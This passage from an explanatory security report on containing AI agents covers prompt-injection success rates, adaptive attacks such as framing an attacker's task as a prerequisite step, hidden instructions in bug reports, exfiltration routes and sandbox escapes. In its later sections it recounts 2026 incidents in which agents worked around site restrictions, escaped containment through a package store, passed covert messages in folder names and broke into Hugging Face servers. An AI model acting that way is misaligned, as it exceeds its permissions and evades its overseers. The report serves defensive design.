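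| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | 16 AI agents sharing notes | Up to 320 in each of 100 scenarios | The agent makes one exact, harmless tool call unrelated to its task | 34 scenarios |

Attackers can compromise a model in many scenarios even when few of their attempts succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the competition, with only 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, which suggests that participants were not running out of ideas.

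Competitors had advantages over a real attacker because they could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which tool call they wanted. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper limit for attacks that have a single turn to work. But most scenarios also required the agent's reply to hide what had happened, so the figures exclude takeovers that a careful user might have noticed. The clerk sees only the agent's summary and might miss some of those too.

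The coding result for Fable 5.1 was due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a separate safety program that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. With the prompt-injection detectors switched off, the strong attacker succeeded in 56.9% of attempts. Every success came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a takeover. The safeguard against dangerous cybersecurity requests had made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. An owner should therefore test the agent as customers will use it, with every fallback and filter in place.

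How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. *INFUSE* (2026) tested mostly smaller or older models and found that 19.6% of attacked runs ended in a takeover on average, ranging from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for a small Gemini model. Haiku completed 53% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 75% without one, so a model that resists takeover may still fail to do its work. In Google DeepMind's tests, attacks succeeded against three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 99 of 100 scenarios each. A company that uses a cheap model to read its mail and a better one to make payments exposes the weaker model to messages from strangers.

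The best models have improved quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models violate their policies, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When the organisers replayed selected attacks, most models failed on nearly every type of violation within ten tries. The 2026 rates of 1.0% and 8.5% within 15 tries are much lower, although the comparison is loose because some of the attacks in the competition came from the agent's own user.

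Agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing show a similar change. Citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards had a 78.6% breach rate by the 200th attempt. In September, Fable 5.1 was breached in 2 of 14 scenarios, also after 200 attempts each. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, but a drop that large probably reflects better models.

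### Attackers who adapt

Most of the good scores come from fixed tests, which replay attacks written earlier. A real attacker can look at a defence and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to make a model break its rules). The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences. The researchers scored each attack and revised the ones that worked, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 people. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

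Two of these defences make the user's request stand out. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted material. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

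Developers responded by using adaptive attackers themselves. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which keeps generating new injections. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Anthropic adds safeguards outside the model. One program inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and another can block dangerous tool calls. With both running, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, although the attackers had developed them against an older model.

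Anthropic also makes the fair criticism of the tests that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. This is convincing for an agent that one company built for itself and watches closely, but less so for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own copy before emailing a victim.

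Stronger attackers also keep breaking models that had looked safe. When Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, its success rate against Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks, without the extra detectors, rose from 2.7% of attempts to 90.9%. Kurakin and colleagues found the same pattern with Gemini 4 Argon. Attackers based on three weaker Gemini models did not break it in any of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts each. With Argon as the attacker, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

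The 34 should not be read as a forecast for the office agent, because Google DeepMind switched off the defences that normally surround its models and asked for harmless actions, which a model may be less inclined to refuse than a theft. The researchers chose these actions to measure whether the model follows a stranger's instructions at all, rather than whether it recognises a crime. They add that an attacker could combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful result. That is a risk in an accounts office, where a fraud can consist of an ordinary change of address followed by an ordinary payment.

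### What a designer has to assume

The evidence supports assuming that a determined attacker will sometimes take over the agent. Better models and filters lower the rate, but nobody has shown that it reaches zero, and even a test with no successes can't show that. In Anthropic's browser test, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 with full safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%, and the result covers only attacks like those in the test.

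Even a low failure rate adds up over a year. Suppose the office agent resists 99.79% of attacks, the figure OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and receives one competent attack on each of 250 working days. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one takeover during the year is about 41%. The real number of attacks could be far lower or higher, and the owner probably doesn't know what it is.

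These figures are useful for choosing a model and for judging whether a filter is worth using, but they should not be the basis for deciding how much power to give the agent. A model's own resistance is not an independent control, and neither is a filter that reads incoming mail, because the filter bases its decision on text that the attacker wrote. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it, and Google DeepMind's researchers likewise advise against relying on the model alone. The owner of the office agent should decide which tools to give it on the assumption that a stranger's email will one day determine which of them it uses.

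## Limit the system's authority to its task

Giving an agent only a few tools helps limit what an attacker could do after taking control of it. Saltzer and Schroeder stated this principle, least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and compared the principle to the military rule of "need to know".

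They also wanted systems to refuse anything not explicitly permitted. If the owner forgets a permission under this rule, the agent fails at a task and staff complain. If the owner instead lists what the agent is forbidden to do and forgets an item, the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

Least privilege still works after a takeover because a hijacker cannot use authority that the system never had. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this on five small AI models that read hostile instructions while working on 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Hagverdiyev recorded each action a model then chose and submitted the same request under four credentials. One allowed any action, and the other three allowed only what the task needed.

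The models chose 2,054 actions outside their tasks. The broad credential allowed 1,649 of these, and the narrow credentials allowed none. The narrow credentials also never blocked a request that the task allowed. Two of them had extra protections, such as proof that the request came from the credential's rightful holder, but these did not change the number of harmful actions, so the benefit came from the narrow permissions.

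Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand and did not check whether the models finished their work correctly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that correct limits hold after a takeover, but it doesn't measure how hard those limits are to write.

### The payment example

Suppose the office agent can make 20 payments a minute of up to $500 each. A stranger who controls it for an hour can take 20 × 60 × $500, or $600,000. If the company's bank refuses to pay out more than $5,000 a day from the agent's account, the hijacker can reach that limit in 30 seconds but can't take any more that day. The loss could still reach $35,000 if nobody notices for a week, so the company also needs a way to detect the theft.

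The bank must enforce the cap, because a hijacked agent can ignore a cap written in its instructions. A cap in a settings file on the agent's computer is only a little better, because the agent may be able to edit the file.

The cap should also apply to the whole account. If the company runs fifty copies of the agent and each has its own $5,000 daily limit, an email that hijacks them all could cost $250,000 a day.

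The cap interferes with some legitimate work. On a day when the office owes its suppliers $8,000, an employee has to pay the last $3,000 another way. The owner can use past payments to choose a cap that covers most days.

### Permissions for a role, a task or an action

Besides capping the agent's spending, the owner has to decide what kinds of actions it can take. OpenAI notes in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid password lets an agent into a system but does not establish what the agent is authorised to do there.

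The simplest approach is to give the agent the permissions of a role, such as everything an accounts clerk might need in a year. A narrower approach gives it only what the current task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the two on 100 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. The comparison used 15 permissions and gave riskier ones more weight.

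Limiting each agent to its department's permissions, instead of granting all 15, removed 27.9% of this weighted authority. Noyan then added a small language model that read each task description and predicted which permissions the task needed. Together, the two limits removed 84.4%, leaving an average of between two and three permissions per task.

Some of those removals were mistakes. The combined system withheld at least one necessary permission from 23% of tasks. When Noyan used a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the predictor, it withheld necessary permissions from 11% of tasks but granted unnecessary ones to 42%. At the same settings, the small model's figures were 21% and 23%. Noyan had decided in advance that a system ready for use should withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met that standard.

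The predictor may also grant whatever permissions an attacker needs if the attacker can write part of the task description. The permissions should therefore come from the clerk's own request, before the agent opens any mail.

Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, demonstrated this order of events on a simulated phone. A user asks an agent to register for an app and fetch the verification code from an email. Based on the request, the system gives the agent temporary permission to read mail from the app's domain, but not to send mail. The verification email also contains an instruction to forward private mail to an attacker. The agent tries to follow it, but the system blocks the attempt. The agent still completes the registration, and the system then withdraws the permission. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

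Permission for a task can still be too broad. An agent that has to pay one invoice needs permission to pay whoever issued it, but not anyone else. An owner can deal with this by checking the details of each action.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, ran a checking program on a separate machine and gave it a list of known payees. In banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office jobs and attacks, the program blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, including payments and password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% when there was no attack.

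The two models in this test had resisted every attack without the checks, so here the list got in the way of some work without preventing any loss. It would be more valuable with a weaker model or a better attacker. Kodathala also found that when two agent products kept their own built-in tools, the model used those and bypassed the checking program. Such a check works only if the agent has no other way to take the same action.

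### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are harmless separately and dangerous together. An agent needs two permissions to leak a confidential file by email: one to read the file and one to send mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for such combinations. Until developers can reliably stop prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

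- It processes material that a stranger could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

The office agent has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, opens the company's files and makes payments. The owner could let it read mail only from known suppliers, but an attacker might take over a supplier's mailbox. Removing its access to the files and accounts would be safer, but the agent would then be of little use to an accounts office. The most practical choice is probably to let it read everything and prepare payments, but require a member of staff to release them.

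Meta doesn't report an experiment on the rule. The nearest evidence comes from *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026). Muruaga built a program that records an agent's actions during a session and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside. It also compares each action with the purpose the user declared at the start. To simulate a complete takeover, Muruaga inserted the attacker's chosen action directly into the agent's work, so the test didn't depend on whether the model would resist the attack.

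| Attacker's aim | Success without the program | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Send out data or money (AgentDojo) | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Delete things (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Alter records, such as calendars or scheduled payments (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Steal data (InjecAgent, another set of attacks) | 100% | 0% |
| Do harm directly (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |

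The program also stopped some legitimate work. In a separate test with attacks present, the agent's completion rate for users' tasks was 13.9 percentage points lower with the program. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some actions that the program would otherwise have refused.

These results depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The program's record also resets each session, so an attacker may be able to get around the program by having the agent copy a secret into its notes in one session and email the notes in a later one.

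### CaMeL: plan the work before reading the mail

Even with few tools, a hijacked model can choose among them. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents outside text from adding steps to the agent's work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside material, and writes the whole job as a short program. Another model reads the outside material, but it has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a name or an amount.

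Ordinary software then runs the program, labels every piece of information with its origin and who may see it, and checks those labels against the owner's rules before using a tool.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay a paint supplier's latest invoice if it is under $500. The planner writes a program that finds the invoice, gets the amount from the reading model and makes the payment if the amount is under $500. If the invoice also contains an instruction to email the company's files to a stranger, the agent won't send them, because the program has no step for that. The invoice could still give a false bank account number, so the owner can use the labels to require that the number come from the company's supplier register rather than an email.

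In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents built from five models. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, it lowered the agents' completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

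Most of the security gain was in older models. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time, but GPT-5.5 resisted them all even without it. Using CaMeL with a current model would therefore noticeably reduce the work the system completes, for little improvement on this test. The better reason to use CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should also hold against attacks nobody has written yet.

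The remaining 0.2% came from agents passing text to one another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database agent and gave a summary to a messaging agent. A hostile sentence in the database ended up in the summary. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as its user's request, so it emailed the applicants' details to a stranger. Each agent was using CaMeL correctly. The researchers then made the agents send instructions and data separately, and no attack succeeded. This change reduced completed work by another 3.2 points on average.

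CaMeL is less suitable for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write steps in advance for everything that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can work, but its agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary ones.

Attackers could also push the agent towards a harmful step already in the plan. For example, most plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it.

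Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before the agent starts. An owner can require, for instance, that the agent obtain approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If any route through the plan lacks this approval, the software rejects the plan and has the planner produce another. The check is deliberately cautious, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Approval for acts that are hard to undo

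Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a related principle, *separation of privilege*. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

The company could similarly have its bank require two employees to approve any payment to a new account. The agent could prepare the payment but not approve it. If the agent's approval counted as one of the two, a hijacker would need to deceive only one employee. The chemical works could apply the same rule to its plant controller, so that venting a tank requires commands from two operators at separate consoles.

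The approvers need information that the agent can't alter. A hijacked agent can describe a theft as "monthly paint order", so the bank should show the approvers the payee, account number and amount from its own records.

People also get tired of approving requests. An approver handling 20 payments a minute would have three seconds for each. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) warns of approval fatigue, and Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

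Experiments on agents' permissions give little idea of how often this happens. Muruaga simulated the approvals, and the tests in *Progent* (2025), which describes a system for controlling each of an agent's actions, assumed an approver who accepts every request for more authority. An owner can usefully make the same assumption when working out how much a hijacker could do.

Keeping human approval makes sense for actions that are both rare and hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier, changing a supplier's account number or deleting the only copy of a file. If the office adds four suppliers a month, someone has time to call each one, using a number from the signed contract.

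### How good limits go wrong

It may not be clear whose job it is to write the rules. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general agent has no equivalent developer, because its purpose is whatever the user asks for next.

The work is manageable for a single agent. For a simulated office with 32 tools, Muruaga sorted the tools into eight kinds of action and wrote seven forbidden pairs and eight longer forbidden sequences. But someone has to review that list whenever the agent gets a new tool. Four of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in the AgentDojo takeover tests did so because a pair was missing from the list.

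Permissions also tend to accumulate, because people complain about missing permissions but usually not about unnecessary ones. Goel gave an agent a job that required only reading and writing files, but also gave it a tool that could run any command on the computer. The agent used that tool in 4 of 10 runs. When Goel removed the tool, the number of runs in which the agent completed the job fell from seven to six. With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

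An extra permission can undermine a limit elsewhere. Suppose the office agent may pay only existing suppliers, but someone later lets it update the supplier register to correct addresses. A hijacker could then add a new supplier and pay it. The owner needs to check who can change each list that a limit depends on, and who can give others permission to change it.

The hardest case is harm that the agent can do without exceeding its legitimate authority. Each direct attack that got past Muruaga's program needed only one action, which the agent was allowed to take. In the accounts office, a dishonest supplier might send an invoice for $499 of paint that it never delivered. The supplier is on the register, the amount is under the limit and paying invoices is the agent's job.

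Narrower permissions won't stop this payment. The payment system would catch the missing paint if it compared each invoice with a delivery record that the agent can't edit. The daily cap still limits the loss from frauds that pass every such comparison.

### Can a broad agent be usefully restricted?

Some people doubt that least privilege can work for general-purpose agents. A company buys such an agent because it can take on jobs that nobody planned for, and each restriction rules out some of those jobs. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a basic conflict between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting that access for safety.

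They illustrate the problem with a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an item in a software project and then to summarise that item. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions for the second request, but the agent would lose useful context. If the system keeps the memory, it has to set the new permissions when that memory may already contain text from a stranger.

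Task-level access control is a good answer to much of this problem. An agent may need many permissions over a year but very few at any one time. Noyan argues that companies settled for role permissions with human staff because changing a person's access for every task was impractical. An agent's tasks arrive as text, so a program can read each one and set the permissions automatically. If the program sees only the user's new request and not the agent's memory, a stranger's text in that memory can't affect the decision. The program will then struggle with a request like "now do the same for the other one", and may have to ask the user what it means.

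A system can also change an agent's permissions during a task without letting the agent decide. According to Muruaga, the current version of *Progent* automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's authority and requires approval for changes that widen it. With automatically written rules, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 3.9% on another test, while none succeeded when people wrote the rules. Automatic rules are therefore a reasonable starting point for an owner who would otherwise have none, but people should write the rules that protect money.

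The objection is much stronger for a request such as "deal with everything in my inbox", because the permissions it needs depend on what strangers have written. CaMeL has the same difficulty, since its planner can't write the steps without reading the mail. The office could have an agent that can only read mail draw up a list of proposed tasks for the clerk to choose from. Each chosen task would go to an agent with permissions for that task alone. The clerk would have to read the list carefully, since a stranger may have written one of the items.

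## Enclose the agent: sandboxes, network limits and credentials

Permissions limit what an agent can do through the tools its owner gave it. But the computer it runs on may also give access to saved passwords, other people's files and the rest of the company's network. If the agent can run programs there, a hijacker may reach all of these without using the payment tool. A *sandbox* is an enclosed computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach.

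Suppose the office agent writes small programs to extract figures from suppliers' spreadsheets. Anyone who hijacks the agent can then run their own programs. The owner can't reliably tell harmful programs from harmless ones, so a good enclosure restricts every program as if it were hostile.

### Process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

A program opens files and network connections by making requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the simplest enclosure, the kernel blocks some of these calls. The owner runs the agent's programs under an account with few rights and writes rules about which folders they can open and which system calls they can make. These rules use little computing power, but someone has to work out what each legitimate program needs. The kernel also enforces the rules, so a flaw in it can let a program get around them.

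A container gives a group of programs its own view of the computer, with separate files, processes and network connections. Developers like containers because they start quickly and run most software unchanged. However, all the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, so their isolation depends on that kernel. It also depends on whoever set up the container, who may have left one of the host computer's folders open to it.

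*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that a strong 2026 model could escape every container in which the researchers had deliberately left a flaw. The paper also cites advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to treat a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it a share of the real hardware. An attacker who defeats the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The extra kernel takes up memory and makes the machine slower to start, although stripped-down virtual machines called microVMs use less memory and start faster.

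Another option is gVisor, a program that sits between a container and the real kernel and handles the container's system calls itself. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes its use for AI agents at a healthcare technology company. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, at most 1% of the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the AI model took to respond. It also made reading files in sequence 20% to 40% slower. That would matter for an agent that searches large archives, but the office agent spends most of its time waiting for the model.

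### A list of permitted network destinations

An agent that can't leave its container may still be able to send data out of it. The owner can prevent much of this by allowing connections only to a list of approved network destinations. The office agent might need only four: the AI model's provider, the mail server, the shared files and the bank. As with the payment cap, something outside the agent's container has to enforce the list.

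Maiti gives each type of agent its own list of allowed destinations. The research agents can reach their model provider, a code-hosting site and a project-management service, and the system blocks and logs any other connection. The lists need maintenance because large internet services often change their network addresses, and developers keep asking for temporary exceptions.

This control depends as much on which destinations are permitted as on how the list is enforced. The office agent's mail server will forward a message to anyone, so an agent that can reach it can in effect send data anywhere. A code-hosting site poses a similar problem if the agent can publish there, because an attacker can read what it publishes.

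Short lists are impractical for an agent that browses the web. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a system called ceLLMate that checks the browser's requests to websites instead of the agent's clicks. Any change the agent makes on a site has to reach the site as a request, so requests are a good place to distinguish a purchase from a search.

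### A broker that holds the credentials

Agents need passwords and access keys, which tend to end up in files the agents can read. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's settings file, including one for the company's code. Every program on another agent's machine could read that agent's file of stored credentials. A hijacker could copy such keys and keep using them from elsewhere after the owner had shut the agent down.

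A credential broker is a separate program that holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf. To pay an invoice, the office agent sends the broker a payment request without a password. The broker checks the request, adds the password, forwards the request to the bank and returns the bank's reply. In Maiti's design, the broker also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests.

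A hijacker can still misuse the broker while they control the agent, so the bank's payment cap remains necessary, but they can't steal the password. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that shows why this protection is useful. A malicious software project could make the program send out the user's access keys before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project. Anthropic has fixed the flaw, but a broker would also protect against similar undiscovered flaws by keeping the keys out of the agent's reach.

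But the broker holds all the keys in one place, so the barrier between it and the agent has to be strong. Maiti also has limited evidence that the whole design works. The company ran nine agents for 90 days and improved their security in stages, and an automated audit found four serious problems with credentials. Maiti matches each of the eleven attack patterns in *Agents of Chaos* to a control and argues that the design therefore covers them all, but this is weaker evidence than having someone try the attacks.

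### What penetration testers found inside two products

Testers at IBM attacked two commercial agent systems in 2025. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that both ran in containers and that the containers gave little protection.

The first product was an assistant that helped developers fix bugs in projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The testers played an outsider who could report a bug but not change any code. They put instructions in a bug report and formatted them to be invisible on the displayed page. When a developer asked the assistant to look at the report, it followed the instructions.

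The product allowed the assistant to run only certain commands, but some of those could start other programs, which let the testers run whatever they liked. They then connected from the container to a server outside the company. They could also reach internal cloud storage that held copies of other projects. An outsider allowed only to report bugs could therefore have reached the code of unrelated projects.

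The developers treated the user's request as a safeguard. They told the testers that anyone who asked the assistant to review a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This makes little sense when the user can't see the instructions.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run code on the provider's computers. Its container did not limit outbound connections and filtered few system calls. It also still contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some stored data persisted between containers, so one customer might have found another's files.

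In this second test, the AI model recognised that the testers' code might be unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers also found a debugging page that ran code without involving the model, so training the model to refuse would not have stopped anyone from using that page.

Eykholt and colleagues call such agents "controllable insiders". The first company's monitoring missed the attack because the activity, like a disloyal employee's, came from inside the company, in this case from a trusted service. The researchers recommend running the agent's code with minimal rights, removing leftover secrets and allowing outbound connections only to approved destinations.

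Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and the testers had access to the first product's code and network diagram, though they believe a determined outsider could have worked out the same information. Wider evidence against relying on lists of commands comes from a study, cited by Rashidi, of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of workaround. Limiting what every command can reach is safer than trying to name the dangerous ones.

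The IBM researchers also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that takes requests through messaging apps and can run commands on its owner's computer. OpenClaw can run its tools in a container, but by default its main session runs outside one, with the same rights as the user. It can therefore change its own program and settings. A hijacker could in theory use a hidden instruction to make OpenClaw turn off its protections, so they would work only as long as the agent left them on.

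### Routes out that a container leaves open

Even a container with no network connection may not enclose the whole agent. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses an imaginary software developer who uses OpenClaw to run a booking business. The agent answers customers' emails, can look up their records and chats with the developer through Telegram. A malicious customer emails it hidden instructions to steal other customers' details.

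The analysis compares the agent's default settings with a container that has no network access. It then adds two controls, one that restricts whom the agent can email and one that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in its replies.

| Way to get the data out | Default settings | Container with no network | Container plus both controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a command that sends it to a website | Open | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
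| Email it to the attacker | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
| Put it in the address of an image that Telegram loads automatically | Open | Open | Mostly closed |
| Put it in a link that the developer has to click | Partly open | Partly open | Mostly closed |
| Overall risk score | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The container blocks the first route because commands run inside it. But the tool that sends messages runs outside the container, so email still works. The image route also avoids the container, because the developer's messaging app makes the connection. EchoLeak used a similar route to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

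Closing one route made no difference to the risk score because the attacker could still use another. The score is likelihood multiplied by impact, with low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3. The theft would have a high impact, so a high likelihood gives 3 × 3 = 9. An attacker has to both hijack the agent and get the data out, so the attack is only as likely as the harder step, and each step is as likely as its easiest route. The likelihood therefore falls to 1, and the score to 3, only when every route out is mostly closed.

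None of these controls makes the agent harder to hijack. All of the improvement comes from limiting what happens afterwards.

Van hamme and colleagues based these scores on expert judgement and did not run the attacks, so the drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that thefts would fall by two-thirds. The list of routes is more useful because an owner can check it against a real system. For the office agent, the owner should ask where each tool runs and which other programs open its output.

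### Which combinations have researchers tested?

Rashidi's survey of 39 papers published between 2023 and 2026 found no direct answer to how much protection an owner gets by combining an enclosure with the permission limits described earlier. Five of the papers propose or test ways of isolating agents, six deal with access control, two cover how agents get credentials, and one covers limits on outbound network traffic.

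None of the isolation or access-control papers compares the two approaches on the same set of attacks or tests whether they work better together. Most authors also test their designs on attacks they devised themselves. For example, one sandbox groups an agent's actions so that the owner can reverse them. In its author's own evaluation, it reportedly stopped every high-risk command and undid every action it tried to undo. Rashidi suggests testing such designs against the workarounds that defeated many of the published command lists.

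The survey may have missed relevant work, as Rashidi acknowledges, and eight of its 17 categories contain only one paper. Still, an owner is unlikely to find a published figure for how much protection a container, a destination list and a broker give together, so they will have to test their own combination.

Rashidi also points out that these papers assume whoever writes the rules gets them right. In practice, people sometimes disagree about what the rules are. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A short check from inside the environment before the models started could have revealed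 the connection.

### Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In that case and in the other incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, the agents were working for the companies that built them and took actions nobody had asked for. No outsider had hijacked them, so the incidents are not evidence of how often a stranger's email can take over an agent. They are still good evidence about enclosures, which have to contain an agent whether or not it has been hijacked.

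*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic did find mistakes in the sandbox's configuration that models had used, although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. This suggests that owners should worry at least as much about how they configure a sandbox as about which one they choose.

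In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more incidents, these on ordinary websites. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

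The enclosure had failed to separate reading the web from acting on it. A list of permitted websites can't separate the two, because an agent sends requests to the same site whether it is reading a page or submitting a form. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. An owner whose agent needs to read websites could give it stored copies or block requests that submit information.

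The most serious incident was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

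The main weakness was a service that OpenAI had deliberately let the agents use. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal package store where they could download it without contacting public websites. The store could reach the internet to fetch new packages, and agents found ways to make it send other requests for them. This gave them the internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny.

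The agents also used the store to communicate, leaving messages for others to find, at first in files and later in folder names. OpenAI's technical report explains that many agents shared one credential for the store by design. Wijk and colleagues add that, as they understand it, the store wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

OpenAI's first repair fixed only part of the problem. After an outage in early July, staff removed the shared credential from new tests, blocked some routes through the store and rebuilt it. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. The credential had made the store easier to misuse, but even without it, one agent could still write something there that another could read.

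Separate layers of containment are valuable because one can hold after another fails. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then got out through the package store, which those controls allowed it to reach.

A credential broker protects only its owner's keys, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents used keys that other people had accidentally published on the internet. Stopping the agents from using other people's keys would have required a network limit without the gap at the package store.

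OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and puts two independent layers of network controls around them. It is also isolating or replacing the services that agents can still reach. It also now prevents agents' workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Later in July, agents with administrator access had set up public entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems.

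These changes required substantial engineering work and delayed OpenAI's research, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But they may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

That view is convincing for laboratories that test highly capable hacking agents and have to give them many tools. An accounts office has an easier job because it can remove routes that OpenAI had to keep open and defend. Its agent doesn't need a package store, because staff can install the necessary software before it starts, and it doesn't need to communicate with other agents.

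### A checklist for judging an enclosure

Whoever runs these checks should work from inside the enclosure, with the agent's own permissions and harmless test data. A system diagram is a useful guide, but it may leave out a forgotten connection.

| Question | How to check | A bad result for the office agent |
|---|---|---|
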